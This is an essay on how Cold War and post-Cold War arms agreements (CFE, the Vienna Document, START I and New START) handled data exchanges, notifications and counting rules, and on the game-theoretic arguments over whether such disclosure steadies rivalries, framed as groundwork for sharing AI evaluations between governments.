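# Data exchanges and notifications under Cold War and post-Cold War arms agreements, and what they imply for sharing AI evaluations

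## What the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and the START treaties exchanged

In arms control, a data exchange is a scheduled, reciprocal handover of figures on military forces in an agreed format. From 1990, the states of Europe, the United States and Canada exchanged data on their troops, tanks, guns and aircraft, and the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) exchanged data on their long-range nuclear weapons. Four agreements set the rules: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the Vienna Document, and two nuclear treaties, START I and New START. Between exchanges, the same states sent each other notifications, which are messages reporting that holdings have changed or that an activity is about to begin.

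The practice rests on the claim that a state will feel less need to arm against the worst case if it knows what its rival has and what the rival is about to do with it. A similar claim would have to hold for rival governments to share the results of AI evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. The arms agreements provide some three decades of experience for checking this claim.

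### Soviet secrecy and the first agreed figures

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet Union did not routinely disclose what forces it had. William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1972 that the Soviet delegation had largely avoided specifics throughout the talks, "particularly when it came to numbers". The hearing is printed in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973). Senator Henry Jackson, in the chair, could give exact American totals of 1,054 launchers on land and 656 at sea. For the Soviet side, Van Cleave had only round numbers of some 1,200 or 1,300 launchers when the talks began and "on the order of 2,000" less than two years later. If one side will not supply figures for its own forces, the other has to rely on estimates.

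Van Cleave was not a neutral witness. He thought the United States had bargained badly, and he had a sympathetic chairman. In recollections published by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, a Soviet participant remembered the talks as hard and sometimes rough, but candid about the central security problems of both countries. The participant does not claim that the Soviet side handed over counts of its missiles. The two accounts conflict more about the mood of the talks than about the figures.

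Soviet officials also kept military information from one another. In a transcript available from the National Security Archive in Washington, a Soviet official recalls that no one tried to educate the Foreign Ministry on military matters when Moscow was working out its approach to the Carter administration. Someone might explain a point to him as a friend, and would then ask him not to reveal who had told him.

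The United States could manage without Soviet figures because it had national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to watch another's forces from outside. These were good but not exact. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined how well the United States could monitor SALT II and found that American intelligence had underestimated the deployment of some Soviet strategic weapons and overestimated the deployment of others, though its record was better after 1970.

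Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, the two sides exchanged figures under a memorandum of understanding and agreed to update them at each session of the Standing Consultative Commission. A consultative commission is the standing body in which treaty parties raise and settle questions about data and compliance. The Soviet Union now declared in its own name that it had 1,398 launchers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 950 launchers of submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and 156 heavy bombers. Of the ICBM launchers, 608 were for missiles with several independently targetable warheads, up from the jointly agreed figure of 576 less than eight months earlier, in November 1978.

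This data was meant to make sure that both sides applied the treaty in the same way. The United States neither needed it for verification nor relied on it. The negotiators had argued for years over whether the Soviet bomber that Americans called Backfire counted as a heavy bomber, and two governments that disagree on such a point will arrive at different totals. Agreeing on a data base reveals the disagreement before anyone alleges cheating. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration of the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. The treaty never entered into force, but Moscow had by then signed a set of agreed figures.

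### From Helsinki to Vienna

European states first exchanged information about military exercises, and only later about numbers of weapons. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the closing document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, they agreed to announce their largest exercises in advance on a voluntary basis. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, they made this a firm commitment and accepted on-site inspection to back it. Diplomats call such steps confidence- and security-building measures, meaning agreed steps that make military activity more predictable without capping forces. The Arms Control Association traces the present European rules back through both texts in *The Vienna Document* (2023).

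A follow-up meeting to the Helsinki conference, held in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, then divided the work between two negotiations. According to *Ensuring military transparency*, by the conference's successor, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), one would deal with confidence-building and the other, among the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, with conventional forces. The first led to the Vienna Document in 1990, and the second led to the CFE Treaty the same year. The two agreements have overlapping members and the same deadline for the annual exchange, and people still confuse them.

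### The four agreements

NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990. The legally binding treaty capped five categories of "treaty-limited equipment" between the Atlantic and the Urals: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Under its *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each party declared its holdings to all the others, by type and place. It set out its chain of command down to the brigade or regiment, and gave each formation's peacetime location, with coordinates, and the number of weapons there. The data went beyond the capped weapons to cover unarmed transport helicopters, training aircraft and "look-alikes" (vehicles that resemble a limited armoured vehicle without counting as one), as well as storage depots, repair units and larger batches of equipment awaiting export. Each party also named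 its "objects of verification", the units and sites open to inspection. The first figures were due on the day of signature, with 90 days for corrections, and the second set was due 30 days after the treaty entered into force. After that, the parties exchanged data every 15 December, with figures valid for the following 1 January.

The Vienna Document does not cap forces or weapons. It applies to all 57 OSCE states and is politically binding but not a treaty, as the German Federal Foreign Office notes in *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). By 15 November each state submits a calendar of the exercises and other activities it will have to announce in the coming year. By 15 December it reports on the organisation of its forces, their manpower, and their major weapons and equipment. States also share their plans to deploy new weapon systems and, during the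 year, information on defence planning and budgets, which the CFE listings do not cover. The zone of application is Europe and Central Asia, but the Arms Control Association points out that the document deals mainly with ground forces. It covers ships and aircraft chiefly when they operate with troops on land, as in an amphibious landing or a parachute assault.

START I, signed in 1991, bound the United States and the Soviet Union, which was succeeded as a party by Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine after its collapse. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control at the end of the Cold War, describes it as the first agreement to make major cuts in both strategic delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and warheads, whereas the SALT agreements had amounted to a freeze. It applied to strategic forces wherever they were located. As in SALT II, the data base was a memorandum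 of understanding, but it had a larger role in START I, and the parties updated it twice a year. It fixed the number of warheads that each existing type of missile would count as carrying, according to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human-rights organisation. This is a counting rule, which is an agreed rule about what counts as one item and how many warheads are attributed to a missile or bomber. Without the memorandum, nobody could have determined whether a party was under its warhead ceiling.

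New START, which the United States and Russia signed on 8 April 2010 and brought into force on 5 February 2011, kept the legal form and lowered the ceilings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *New START Treaty* lists the limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. The treaty, its protocol and its technical annexes are all legally binding. The parties updated their data twice a year, and each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number so the other side could track it through the data. Once a year they also exchanged telemetry, the performance data a missile transmits during a flight test, for an equal number of launches, up to five. Their consultative commission was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, and they sent notifications through the Nuclear Risk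 Reduction Centers, linked offices in Washington and Moscow.

| | CFE Treaty | Vienna Document | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | Signed 1990 | Adopted 1990, last revised 2011 | Signed 1991 | Signed 2010 |
| **Parties** | NATO and former Warsaw Pact states | 57 OSCE states | United States; Soviet Union, then four successor states | United States and Russia |
| **Area** | Atlantic to the Urals | Europe and Central Asia | Strategic forces wherever based | Strategic forces wherever based |
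| **Caps on forces** | Yes, on five categories of weapon | None | Yes, on delivery vehicles and warheads | Yes, on delivery vehicles, launchers and deployed warheads |
| **Binding force** | Legal | Political | Legal | Legal |
| **Scheduled exchange** | Holdings by unit and site, every 15 December | Organisation, manpower and major weapons, by 15 December; defence plans and budgets during the year | Data base of strategic arms, twice a year | Data base of strategic arms, twice a year; telemetry once a year |
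| **Messages in between** | Changes in organisation and in unit holdings | Changes in unit structure; notice of large exercises | Changes in holdings; notice of missile launches | Changes in holdings; notice of missile launches |

The Vienna Document is the only one of the four agreements still operating in late 2026, and Russia has not participated in it since March 2022. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. START I expired in 2009, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of its extended term.

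### Stocks, changes and activities

Writers on these agreements tend to call everything the parties told each other "transparency", which hides some important differences. A scheduled data exchange lists what a state holds, and where, on a given date. The CFE listing of 15 December is the clearest example.

Notifications of change keep that description current. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, a CFE party had to announce a permanent change in the organisation of its forces at least 42 days ahead. If a unit's holdings in one of the five categories had changed by 10 per cent or more since the last annual exchange, the party had to report the change and the new figure within five days of the change. New START also required notifications for nuclear forces, including notice within 48 hours when a treaty-limited item left a production facility.

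Notice of an activity covers what a state's forces are about to do, and the state may have to give it even when its holdings have not changed. The Vienna Document requires such notice for exercises above a certain size, and New START requires it for missile test launches. SALT II already included both an agreed data base of holdings and advance notice of certain ICBM test launches.

The CFE listings gave a unit's peacetime location, so a brigade that had left its barracks for a training ground near a border would still be correctly listed at its barracks. A neighbour worried about surprise attack therefore learns little from accurate stock figures and needs notice of the movement. Stock figures matter more to a neighbour worried about a slow build-up, since even faithful announcements of every large exercise will not disclose how many tanks are in storage. A state can also continue some notifications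 after it stops exchanging data. According to NTI, when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it undertook to keep notifying the United States of test launches.

### Disclosure with limits and without them

Parties to the CFE and START agreements exchanged figures that could be checked against agreed limits. Under New START, the warhead totals that the United States published, which NTI collects, were 1,538 for the United States and 1,648 for Russia in October 2015. Russia was above the limit of 1,550, but the limit did not take effect until 5 February 2018. The totals published later that month were 1,350 and 1,444. Each total can be compared directly with the limit, so a false one would conceal a breach or misreport compliance.

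The Vienna Document sets no limit against which to check a reported figure, so a state could report that it had doubled its tank force and still be in compliance. Its neighbours can compare the new figure with last year's or with their own intelligence, and they may ask the state to explain anything that worries them. They gain some predictability, but any restraint on the state comes only from its knowing that it is being watched.

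Legal form and the presence of limits are separate matters, though they go together in these four cases. A political commitment should be easier to revise than a treaty, and for a time the Vienna Document was. The OSCE states updated it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011, and in 2010 they adopted a procedure under which agreed changes normally take effect at once. But the states still have to agree, and Russia and the Western states have wanted a new text at different times. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia proposed modernising the document several times before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. The German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for the absence of any update since 2016 and notes that Russia rejected a package from Germany and 33 co-sponsors in 2019. The CFE parties found some flexibility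 inside a binding treaty by classing changes to the reporting format as minor technical matters.

Whether an agreement limited arms matters more than its legal form for judging the claim that disclosure steadies a rivalry. If relations grew calmer while the CFE Treaty or START I was working, the cause might have been the data, the cuts that the data helped to verify, or the political thaw that made both possible. The Vienna Document comes closest to a test of disclosure alone, but inspections and a general improvement in East–West relations accompanied its data exchanges too.

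## Deciding whether disclosure will calm or alarm a rival

A government that gives its rival a list of its weapons cannot be sure how the rival will react. There are four arguments for expecting the rival to grow calmer. They rest on different assumptions about why states arm and fight, so a fact that refutes one may not refute another. In some situations, though, accurate figures do harm, and in others they make no difference.

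### Arming against an imagined force

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

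Suppose two rival states would each prefer that both stay lightly armed, that each arms mainly because it fears falling behind, and that neither knows what the other has. A cautious planner will arm against the largest force the rival might plausibly have. If the planner learns that the actual force is smaller, the planner has less reason to build.

Jervis accepts the argument provided that each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. He uses two games to show why this matters. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, which each prefers to the rabbit he could catch alone. The hunt fails only if someone fears that another hunter will run off after a rabbit. Information can give states in that situation the assurance they need about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A state with proof that its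 rival has disarmed therefore knows it can get the outcome it most wants, and it will hold back only if it expects to face the same rival repeatedly.

None of this requires trust, according to Schelling (2005) in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960. Enemies who expect the worst of each other still share an interest in avoiding a war that starts from panic or a false alarm. He recalled that ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages and even spies, because the spies could carry authentic information home. *Strategy and Arms Control*, his 1961 book with Morton Halperin, gives three aims for arms control: making war less likely, making it less destructive, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. Better estimates of the rival's forces serve the third aim most directly.

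### A worked example: between 100 and 300 missiles

A state that believes its rival has between 100 and 300 missiles, and wants to match the highest number the rival might have, will build 300. If the rival has only 180 and follows the same rule, it will see the 300 and build 120 more. The rival will then have the 300 missiles the first state thought it might have, and the two states will have 600 between them.

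If the rival declares 180 and the first state believes it, the first state cuts its programme from 300 to 180. The rival then has no larger force to match, so the two states stop at a total of 360.

Now suppose the rival has 290 and credibly says so. The first state's planned total falls by only 10. A planner who builds against the top of the range never has to revise upwards as long as the true number lies inside it. But the disclosure is still bad news, because if the planner had thought every number from 100 to 300 equally likely, the average guess was 200, and the rival has 90 more than that. A government that had been building slowly towards 300 as insurance may now build faster towards a slightly smaller total, put more of its forces on alert or look for allies.

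If the first state does not believe the declaration, it still builds 300 missiles. If it partly believes the declaration, the result falls in between. Suppose inspectors can verify a declared figure only to within 20 per cent. If the rival declares 180, it could have at most 216, so the first state can build 84 fewer missiles. If the rival declares 290, it could have as many as 348, which is above the ceiling the first state had already worked out, so the first state builds no fewer.

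All these results depend on the habit of building against the worst case. The programmes look different if planners work from their average guess:

| Rival's declaration | Programme built against the top of the range | Programme built against the average guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 |
| 180, believed | 180 | 180 |
| 290, believed | 290 | 290 |
| Any figure, not believed | 300 | 200 |

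Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, rejected what he called the received doctrine that Americans always expected larger Russian programmes than the Russians carried out, added a further margin for the worst case, and so locked themselves into spending. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives him some support, since it found that American estimates had been too low for some Soviet weapons and too high for others. A state that plans on its average guess of 200 missiles would build 20 fewer if it believed a declaration of 180, and 90 more if it believed a declaration of 290. For such a state, disclosure reduces arms only where earlier estimates were too high, and no one can be sure of that before the figures arrive.

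### Agreeing on who would win

The second argument is about war itself and would hold even if neither state changed its arms programme. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because both sides lose lives and money in a war, there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He then asks what stops rational leaders from finding it. One of his answers is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents do not, and have reasons to misrepresent them.

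In his illustration, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give both that much. If they agree that the odds are even, each expects $50 less $20, or $30, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If the first state puts its own chance of winning at p and the second puts its own at r, they expect 100p − 20 and 100r − 20 dollars from fighting, so an acceptable split exists only if p + r is no greater than 1.4. With these costs, each state can be 70 per cent confident of victory and a deal is still available. Disclosure therefore only has to reduce the states' confidence enough to bring p + r down to 1.4, even if their estimates still disagree.

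The obstacle is that a state can gain from lying. It may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide its strength if revealing it would make its forces easier to attack. Fearon shows that a statement then conveys nothing if the speaker risks nothing by making it. If the listener eased its demands whenever a speaker sounded determined, every speaker would try to sound determined, and the listener would learn to ignore it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but the German government had discounted it in advance. Three days earlier its secretary of state had written to the ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

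The holdings declared in a data exchange help two rivals agree on their relative strength only if the recipient can check them or if a false declaration would seriously harm the state that makes it.

Even verified figures cover only part of what Fearon calls private information. Two states can agree on who would win a war and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer for the thing in dispute, which a count of tanks doesn't measure. Fearon also argues that some wars arise because states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. A declining state may know that its rival is growing stronger and fear the terms the rival will demand later. Accurate annual figures would not relieve that fear, and could increase it if they showed the rival growing steadily.

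*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, many pairs of states will misjudge each other for decades without fighting. Two rivals that exchange data and stay at peace might well have stayed at peace without the exchange.

### Accepting a disclosure that hurts

A state's willingness to reveal information may matter more than what it reveals. Fearon's general rule, which he applies to threats, is that a signal is informative only if a different kind of state might be unwilling to send it. A threat is therefore convincing when an irresolute state would shrink from making it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd is most closely associated with applying the same logic to reassurance. A concession reassures a rival when an aggressive state would be unwilling to give up so much.

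Disclosure can work this way if it harms a state with aggressive plans more than a state without them. Suppose a reputation for limited aims is worth 20 to any state. A defensive state that opens its bases and lists its units loses 5, in effort and privacy. An expansionist state that does the same loses 50, because it gives up the chance of surprise. The defensive state will disclose and the expansionist one will refuse, so the rival can tell them apart. If both kinds would lose 5, both will disclose, and the rival learns nothing about their aims. If both would lose 30, both will refuse.

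The argument's weak point is its assumption that only aggressors have much to lose from disclosure. A state with modest aims and an army weaker than it looks may fear inspectors as much as any aggressor does, so its refusal is little evidence of aggressive intent. An expansionist state that does not plan to attack for ten years may lose little by accepting disclosure in the meantime.

Talk alone is sometimes enough to reassure a rival. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two states that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither does, but there is a small chance that the other will arm whatever happens. Under certain conditions, this small doubt makes an arms race inevitable because each state arms out of fear of the other. But if states that always arm are rare enough, letting the two talk first can bring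 the chance of a race close to zero. This differs from Fearon's result because his states are bargaining over a prize and can get more of it by bluffing successfully, while the states in this model mostly want the same outcome and fear missing it.

### Routine as a source of warning

The fourth argument is that regular disclosure may give warning of an attack even if it changes no one's mind. If a rival that has been sending data on fixed dates and giving notice of its exercises decides to attack, it must stop reporting, send false figures or report its preparations, and any of these may alert its neighbours.

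Jervis similarly argues that no inspection system can guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later. Inspection can, however, relieve present worries and warn of coming danger, so a state need not arm today against everything that might happen tomorrow. Breaking one large transaction into many small ones has a similar effect, because each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. An annual data exchange divides a long commitment in this way. Zagorski (2024), in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE after the War*, similarly argues that arms control can reduce the risk only of an unintended war, though it can give more warning of an intended one.

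A missing report is informative only when peaceful states report reliably. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance in a given year that a neighbour is preparing an attack, and that a state preparing an attack would fail to report 90 per cent of the time. If peaceful states miss 1 per cent of their reports, a missing report raises the chance that an attack is coming to about 8 per cent, which is enough to justify urgent questions. If peaceful states miss 30 per cent through carelessness, it raises the chance to only about 0.3 per cent. Schelling feared something similar when he imagined a warning network, built for mutual reassurance, that produced too many false alarms.

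An attacker can also foresee that a missing report will expose it, and send a plausible false one instead. The argument is therefore strongest for preparations that are hard to hide from satellites, where a false report would itself be evidence.

### When it pays to leave a rival guessing

Unlike the states discussed so far, a weak state may have a great deal to fear from disclosing the truth. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives a model in which disclosure drives a weak state to arm.

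A big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none at first but can invest in trying to acquire them. The big power cannot see whether the small one has tried or succeeded, but inspectors could find out without error. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who would attack even a state with such weapons, or an opportunist, who attacks if he knows the small power is unarmed but not if he knows it is armed. The small power's leader also has a small chance of being someone who might share weapons with terrorists. Even an armed small power therefore has a reason to stay silent, because the big power might take an open display of weapons as a sign of such a leader.

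Some invented numbers show how the model works. The big power's leader has a 30 per cent chance of being a dove, a 60 per cent chance of being an opportunist and a 10 per cent chance of being a hawk. If attacked, the small power loses 100 if it is unarmed and 60 if it has the weapons to fight back.

With full disclosure, an unarmed small power faces attack from both opportunists and hawks, so its chance of being attacked is 70 per cent and its expected loss is 70. An armed one faces attack only from hawks and has an expected loss of 6, so the weapons are worth 64 to it. With no disclosure, the big power has to decide without knowing whether the small power is armed, so acquiring weapons in secret cannot change the chance of an attack and can only reduce the loss if one comes. If doubt holds back a third of the opportunists, the chance of attack is 50 per cent, and weapons that reduce the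 loss from an attack by 40 are worth 20.

If the weapons also cost 20, a demand for disclosure makes the small power certain to buy them. Under ambiguity, it is indifferent between buying and not buying, and in the model's equilibrium it buys them only some of the time, often enough to keep opportunists unsure.

The preferences of the big power's leaders weaken the case for inspections just as much. The inspectors' findings would not change what a hawk or a dove does. Both only want the small power to stay unarmed, so they prefer ambiguity. An opportunist may want inspections because he would use the result to decide whether to attack. When Baliga and Sjöström let the big power send a message first, they find an equilibrium in which only opportunists demand inspections and the small power responds by arming.

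This result holds when the cost of the weapons is in a middle range. If they are expensive enough, the weak state will not arm even when it has to disclose, and the usual case for inspections holds. If they are very cheap, it will probably arm either way, and opportunists at least are better off knowing. Ambiguity can also hurt the weak state, because some opportunists will attack an armed state that they would have left alone had they known it was armed. According to the article, Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The ambiguity did not prevent the 2003 invasion.

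Disclosure may be more dangerous for a state with more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other to strike first if it is becoming strong. Any clear figure then invites an attack from one of them, and under some conditions in the model the state does best to disclose nothing definite.

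It is unclear how far this applies to the Soviet–American exchanges, because the 2008 model has one strong side and one weak side. When two states can each destroy the other in retaliation, learning that the rival has 180 missiles rather than 250 does not create an opening to attack, provided that enough of the 180 would survive a first strike. Whether enough would survive depends on more than the total number.

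Schelling's main point was that the same information can steady a rivalry or unsettle it, depending on who can use it and how. A reconnaissance satellite may discourage an attack by warning the defender, or it may help the attacker find targets. He even counted some kinds of secrecy as security that both sides could value. If mobile missiles survive because the other side doesn't know which railway line they are on, both sides might agree not to look.

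### Conflicts about aims

Disclosure may also leave a conflict unchanged. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) takes three motives for war from Thucydides and Hobbes: greed, fear and honour. Better figures can ease a fear that rests on bad figures, but they also give a greedy state a more reliable idea of what it can take, and they are irrelevant to a quarrel over honour.

Even where fear is the motive, not knowing the numbers is only part of the problem. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of rivalries in the 19th and 20th centuries that did not end in war, lists imperfect intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, problems of interpretation and problems of control as sources of uncertainty. A data exchange can supply figures where intelligence is imperfect, but it does much less for a government that has the right figures and cannot tell what the weapons are for. Analysts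 at RAND, the research corporation that advised the US Air Force, treated this as a separate problem and looked for ways to tell cooperative opponents from uncooperative ones when the evidence on both capabilities and intentions was ambiguous.

Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, and they treated an aggressor as an insecure defender of the status quo. An exact count of German aircraft would not have corrected this mistake, since an insecure state and an aggressive one may want the same number of aircraft.

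Zagorski takes as his motto Timothy Crawford's remark that arms control is easiest to achieve and most likely to work when states need it least. The theory suggests the same is true of disclosure. Rivals who mostly want restraint and misjudge each other's forces have the most to gain from exchanging figures and the least reason to refuse. An exchange would be harder to agree on, and less useful, if the rivals had incompatible aims.

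### The conditions for a calming effect

The recipient has to believe the figures. The arguments from worst-case planning and from private information both fail otherwise, as the missile example shows, where the declaration was not believed. A general reputation for honesty is not enough. The recipient must be able to verify a figure to within a narrower margin than its existing estimate, or the figure will not change its plans. Zagorski argues that verified transparency under the CFE Treaty reassured the parties enough to encourage them to disarm well below their limits, and his claim depends on the transparency being verified.

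Disclosure also has to be reciprocal. Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that discloses alone lets its rival plan precisely but must still plan for the worst case itself. Reciprocity also lets each side respond to withheld figures by withholding its own next set. Schelling saw a similar incentive in the pause in nuclear testing around 1960, which both governments kept without a signed agreement because each expected the other to resume testing if it did.

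Next, the two sides need to be in rough balance, or to have agreed limits that make up for an imbalance. Otherwise, a true figure may expose a weakness worth attacking, as in the 2008 model, or a lead worth chasing, as with the rival that has 290 missiles. If the two states had agreed on a ceiling of 300 each, a declaration of 290 would have been evidence of compliance, and the state that received it would have known that its rival could lawfully add at most ten more. The sides can be in balance without equal numbers, as long as neither could gain by attacking once it learns the truth. This is easier to arrange when both can survive a first strike and retaliate.

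Finally, the figures must not help an attacker. A national total seldom does, but a list of coordinates may if the weapons there cannot move and the rival's missiles are accurate enough to hit them. This condition conflicts with credibility, because the details that let a rival check a declaration are often the ones that would let it aim. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled this tension. An exchange that was once safe can also become dangerous while its format stays the same. Schelling warned that a satellite both sides had welcomed for its warnings could, a year later, become an aid to surprise attack. According to reports that Zagorski cites, NATO states suspended the CFE Treaty in 2023, after Russia had left it, partly because the data on American deployments that they sent to Belarus, which was still a party, could reach Moscow.

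## Choosing what to count and how

Two states cannot compare their figures until they agree on what each figure counts. An American Trident submarine with 24 missile tubes could enter a data exchange as one vessel, as 24 launchers or as some number of warheads that depends on the counting rule. Under START I it counted as 192 warheads because, as Pifer (2010) explains in *New START*, each missile of its type counted as eight, whatever it carried. Under New START it would have counted as about 96 with the average American load of 2011, and as none while in dry dock with its tubes empty. A government that received the figure 192 one year and 96 the next, without knowing the rule had changed, would wrongly conclude that its rival had halved its force.

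The choice of unit also determines what inspectors must examine, and it gives each side a reason to prefer weapons that add little to its counted total.

### Defining a tank

The CFE negotiators defined their categories largely by measurement. In the treaty text printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), a battle tank is a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres with a full circle of fire. The weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour, so stripping these from a tank does not change its category. A lighter vehicle with a 75-millimetre gun is also limited if it weighs at least six tonnes. It is then a "heavy armament combat vehicle", a kind of armoured combat vehicle of which each alliance could have only 1,500. The other two kinds carry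 infantry. A vehicle with a cannon of at least 20 millimetres is an infantry fighting vehicle, and one with a smaller weapon is normally a personnel carrier. Artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres.

Some of the definitions still depend on what designers "primarily" intended, which is open to dispute. The parties therefore added a protocol that lists existing types by name, so nobody has to weigh a listed model or debate its purpose. The parties can add new models to the list without amending the treaty.

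Look-alikes, which share a chassis with a limited vehicle but have no gun of 20 millimetres or more and cannot transport an infantry squad, were harder to deal with. If the parties had counted them, headquarters and signals units would have used up part of the ceiling, but if they had ignored them, a state could have passed off surplus carriers as look-alikes. They chose to report look-alikes without counting them toward the ceiling. The charts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* list look-alikes in their own column beside each unit's armoured combat vehicles. An inspector who finds 60 similar vehicles at a base that declared 40 carriers and 20 look-alikes knows which 20 to look inside. Armoured ambulances go in neither column because they have special status under the Geneva Convention.

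The same annex sets the level of detail. Below the brigade or regiment, a battalion has its own line if it is independent or stationed apart from its parent unit. Air forces report down to the wing and the independent squadron. Each unit keeps its record number from one exchange to the next, and its coordinates must be accurate to the nearest 10 seconds, which is about 300 metres from north to south. A division's total is the sum of its units' holdings. This detail makes a false declaration harder to sustain than if states declared only a national total. Inspectors cannot count 5,000 tanks across a country, but they can count the 31 declared at one barracks. A state that wants to hide a tank has to falsify a particular line without knowing whether inspectors will choose to check it.

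### Counting soldiers, plans and money

None of the CFE charts has a column for soldiers, and each describes forces on a single date. The Vienna Document's reports add manpower, deployment plans and budgets. Manpower matters because a brigade with all its tanks but only a third of its crews is not ready to fight. Plans and budgets give neighbours some idea of how forces might change over the next few years.

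Military budgets and plans are poorer units than tanks, as any measure of AI capability is likely to be. Two people counting the tanks in a shed should get the same number, but they may disagree when comparing the budget of a conscript army with that of a professional one. A government can also change its plans without having lied about them.

The Vienna Document can tolerate loosely defined counting units because it has no ceilings. If a state puts a vehicle in the wrong column, its neighbours get slightly inaccurate information, but nobody has to decide whether the state has broken a limit. A CFE party close to its ceiling could gain a real military advantage from the same error, which is why the CFE negotiators took such care to define equipment in millimetres and tonnes.

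### Charging missiles with warheads

Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone. The START I negotiators therefore counted launchers and bombers and assigned each a fixed number of warheads. The agreed data base listed the numbers for existing types. The U.S. State Department's text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* assigns each new missile type the largest number of warheads with which its owner had flight-tested it. The other side could follow those tests partly through telemetry.

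The drafters expected evasion, so a missile that released three warheads in a test and then went through the motions of releasing seven more counted as carrying ten. A large new missile with one small warhead could also count as carrying more than one, because its owner might add others later. For such a missile, the parties took 40 per cent of the weight it could throw (its throw-weight), divided that by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and rounded down. With a throw-weight of 1,050 kilograms and a warhead of 100 kilograms, the result before rounding is 4.2, so the missile counted as carrying at least four.

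START I also counted every deployed launcher as holding a missile. A new silo counted once its concrete was poured or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

START I counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, for up to 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. Any other nuclear bomber counted as one, however many bombs it could carry. Pifer traces this rule to American negotiators, who argued that bombers are slower than missiles, can turn back and have to get past air defences. The treaty's warhead totals therefore partly reflected a judgement about which weapons were most dangerous, which favoured the side with more bombers.

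New START replaced most of this with an actual count. In the treaty text reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the number of warheads on missiles is the number of "reentry vehicles emplaced" on them. A launcher counts as deployed only when it contains a missile, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense. The change suited the United States, whose navy put different numbers of warheads on identical missiles. It also meant inspectors would have to check how many warheads individual missiles carried.

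The negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead instead of counting the weapons actually on board. The official explanation, which Pifer also gives, is that neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so an actual count would have been zero. American officials told Kristensen (2010) that the United States had wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers. The two accounts are compatible, since the obvious alternative to counting zero was to count the weapons in storage, which required the access Russia refused. Neither account explains why the negotiators chose one. Kristensen asked why they had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, which he gave as the medium load.

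### From 5,900 warheads to 1,800

Pifer and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) both report that the United States had more than 5,900 warheads under START I's counting rules in July 2009, the last exchange before that treaty expired. The first New START data described forces on 5 February 2011. They listed 1,800 US warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,537 Russian warheads on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. The US count had fallen by some 4,100 warheads in 19 months.

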